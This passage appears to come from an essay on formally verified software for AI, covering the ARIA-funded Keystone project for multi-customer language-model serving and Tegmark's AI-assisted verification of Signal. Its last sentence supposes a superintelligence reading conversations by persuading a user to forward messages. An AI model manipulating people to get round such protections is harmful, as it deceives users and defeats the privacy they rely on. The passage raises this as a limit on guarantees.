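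The Keystone project is working on software for ordinary data centers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project's goal as software that runs language models for many customers, with machine-checked guarantees of correctness. The main worries are denial of service and leaks between customers whose requests share a processor. The British research agency ARIA funds the project through a program based on the idea that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", though this is less true of specifications than of proofs.

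Tegmark has also joined an effort to verify the messaging app Signal. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) promised "the first ever formally verified messaging app". He reported that when people wrote the specification, AI systems produced both a program and a proof for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI systems have since become much better at proofs, so these rates are a poor guide to what is feasible now.

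Tegmark's phrase suggests a guarantee for the whole app. To provide one, the Lean effort would have to cover the parts that Google DeepMind's proofs leave out, as well as the phone's operating system. Even that guarantee would not cover the app's users. A superintelligence could read a conversation without breaking the encryption by persuading one of the two people to forward the messages.
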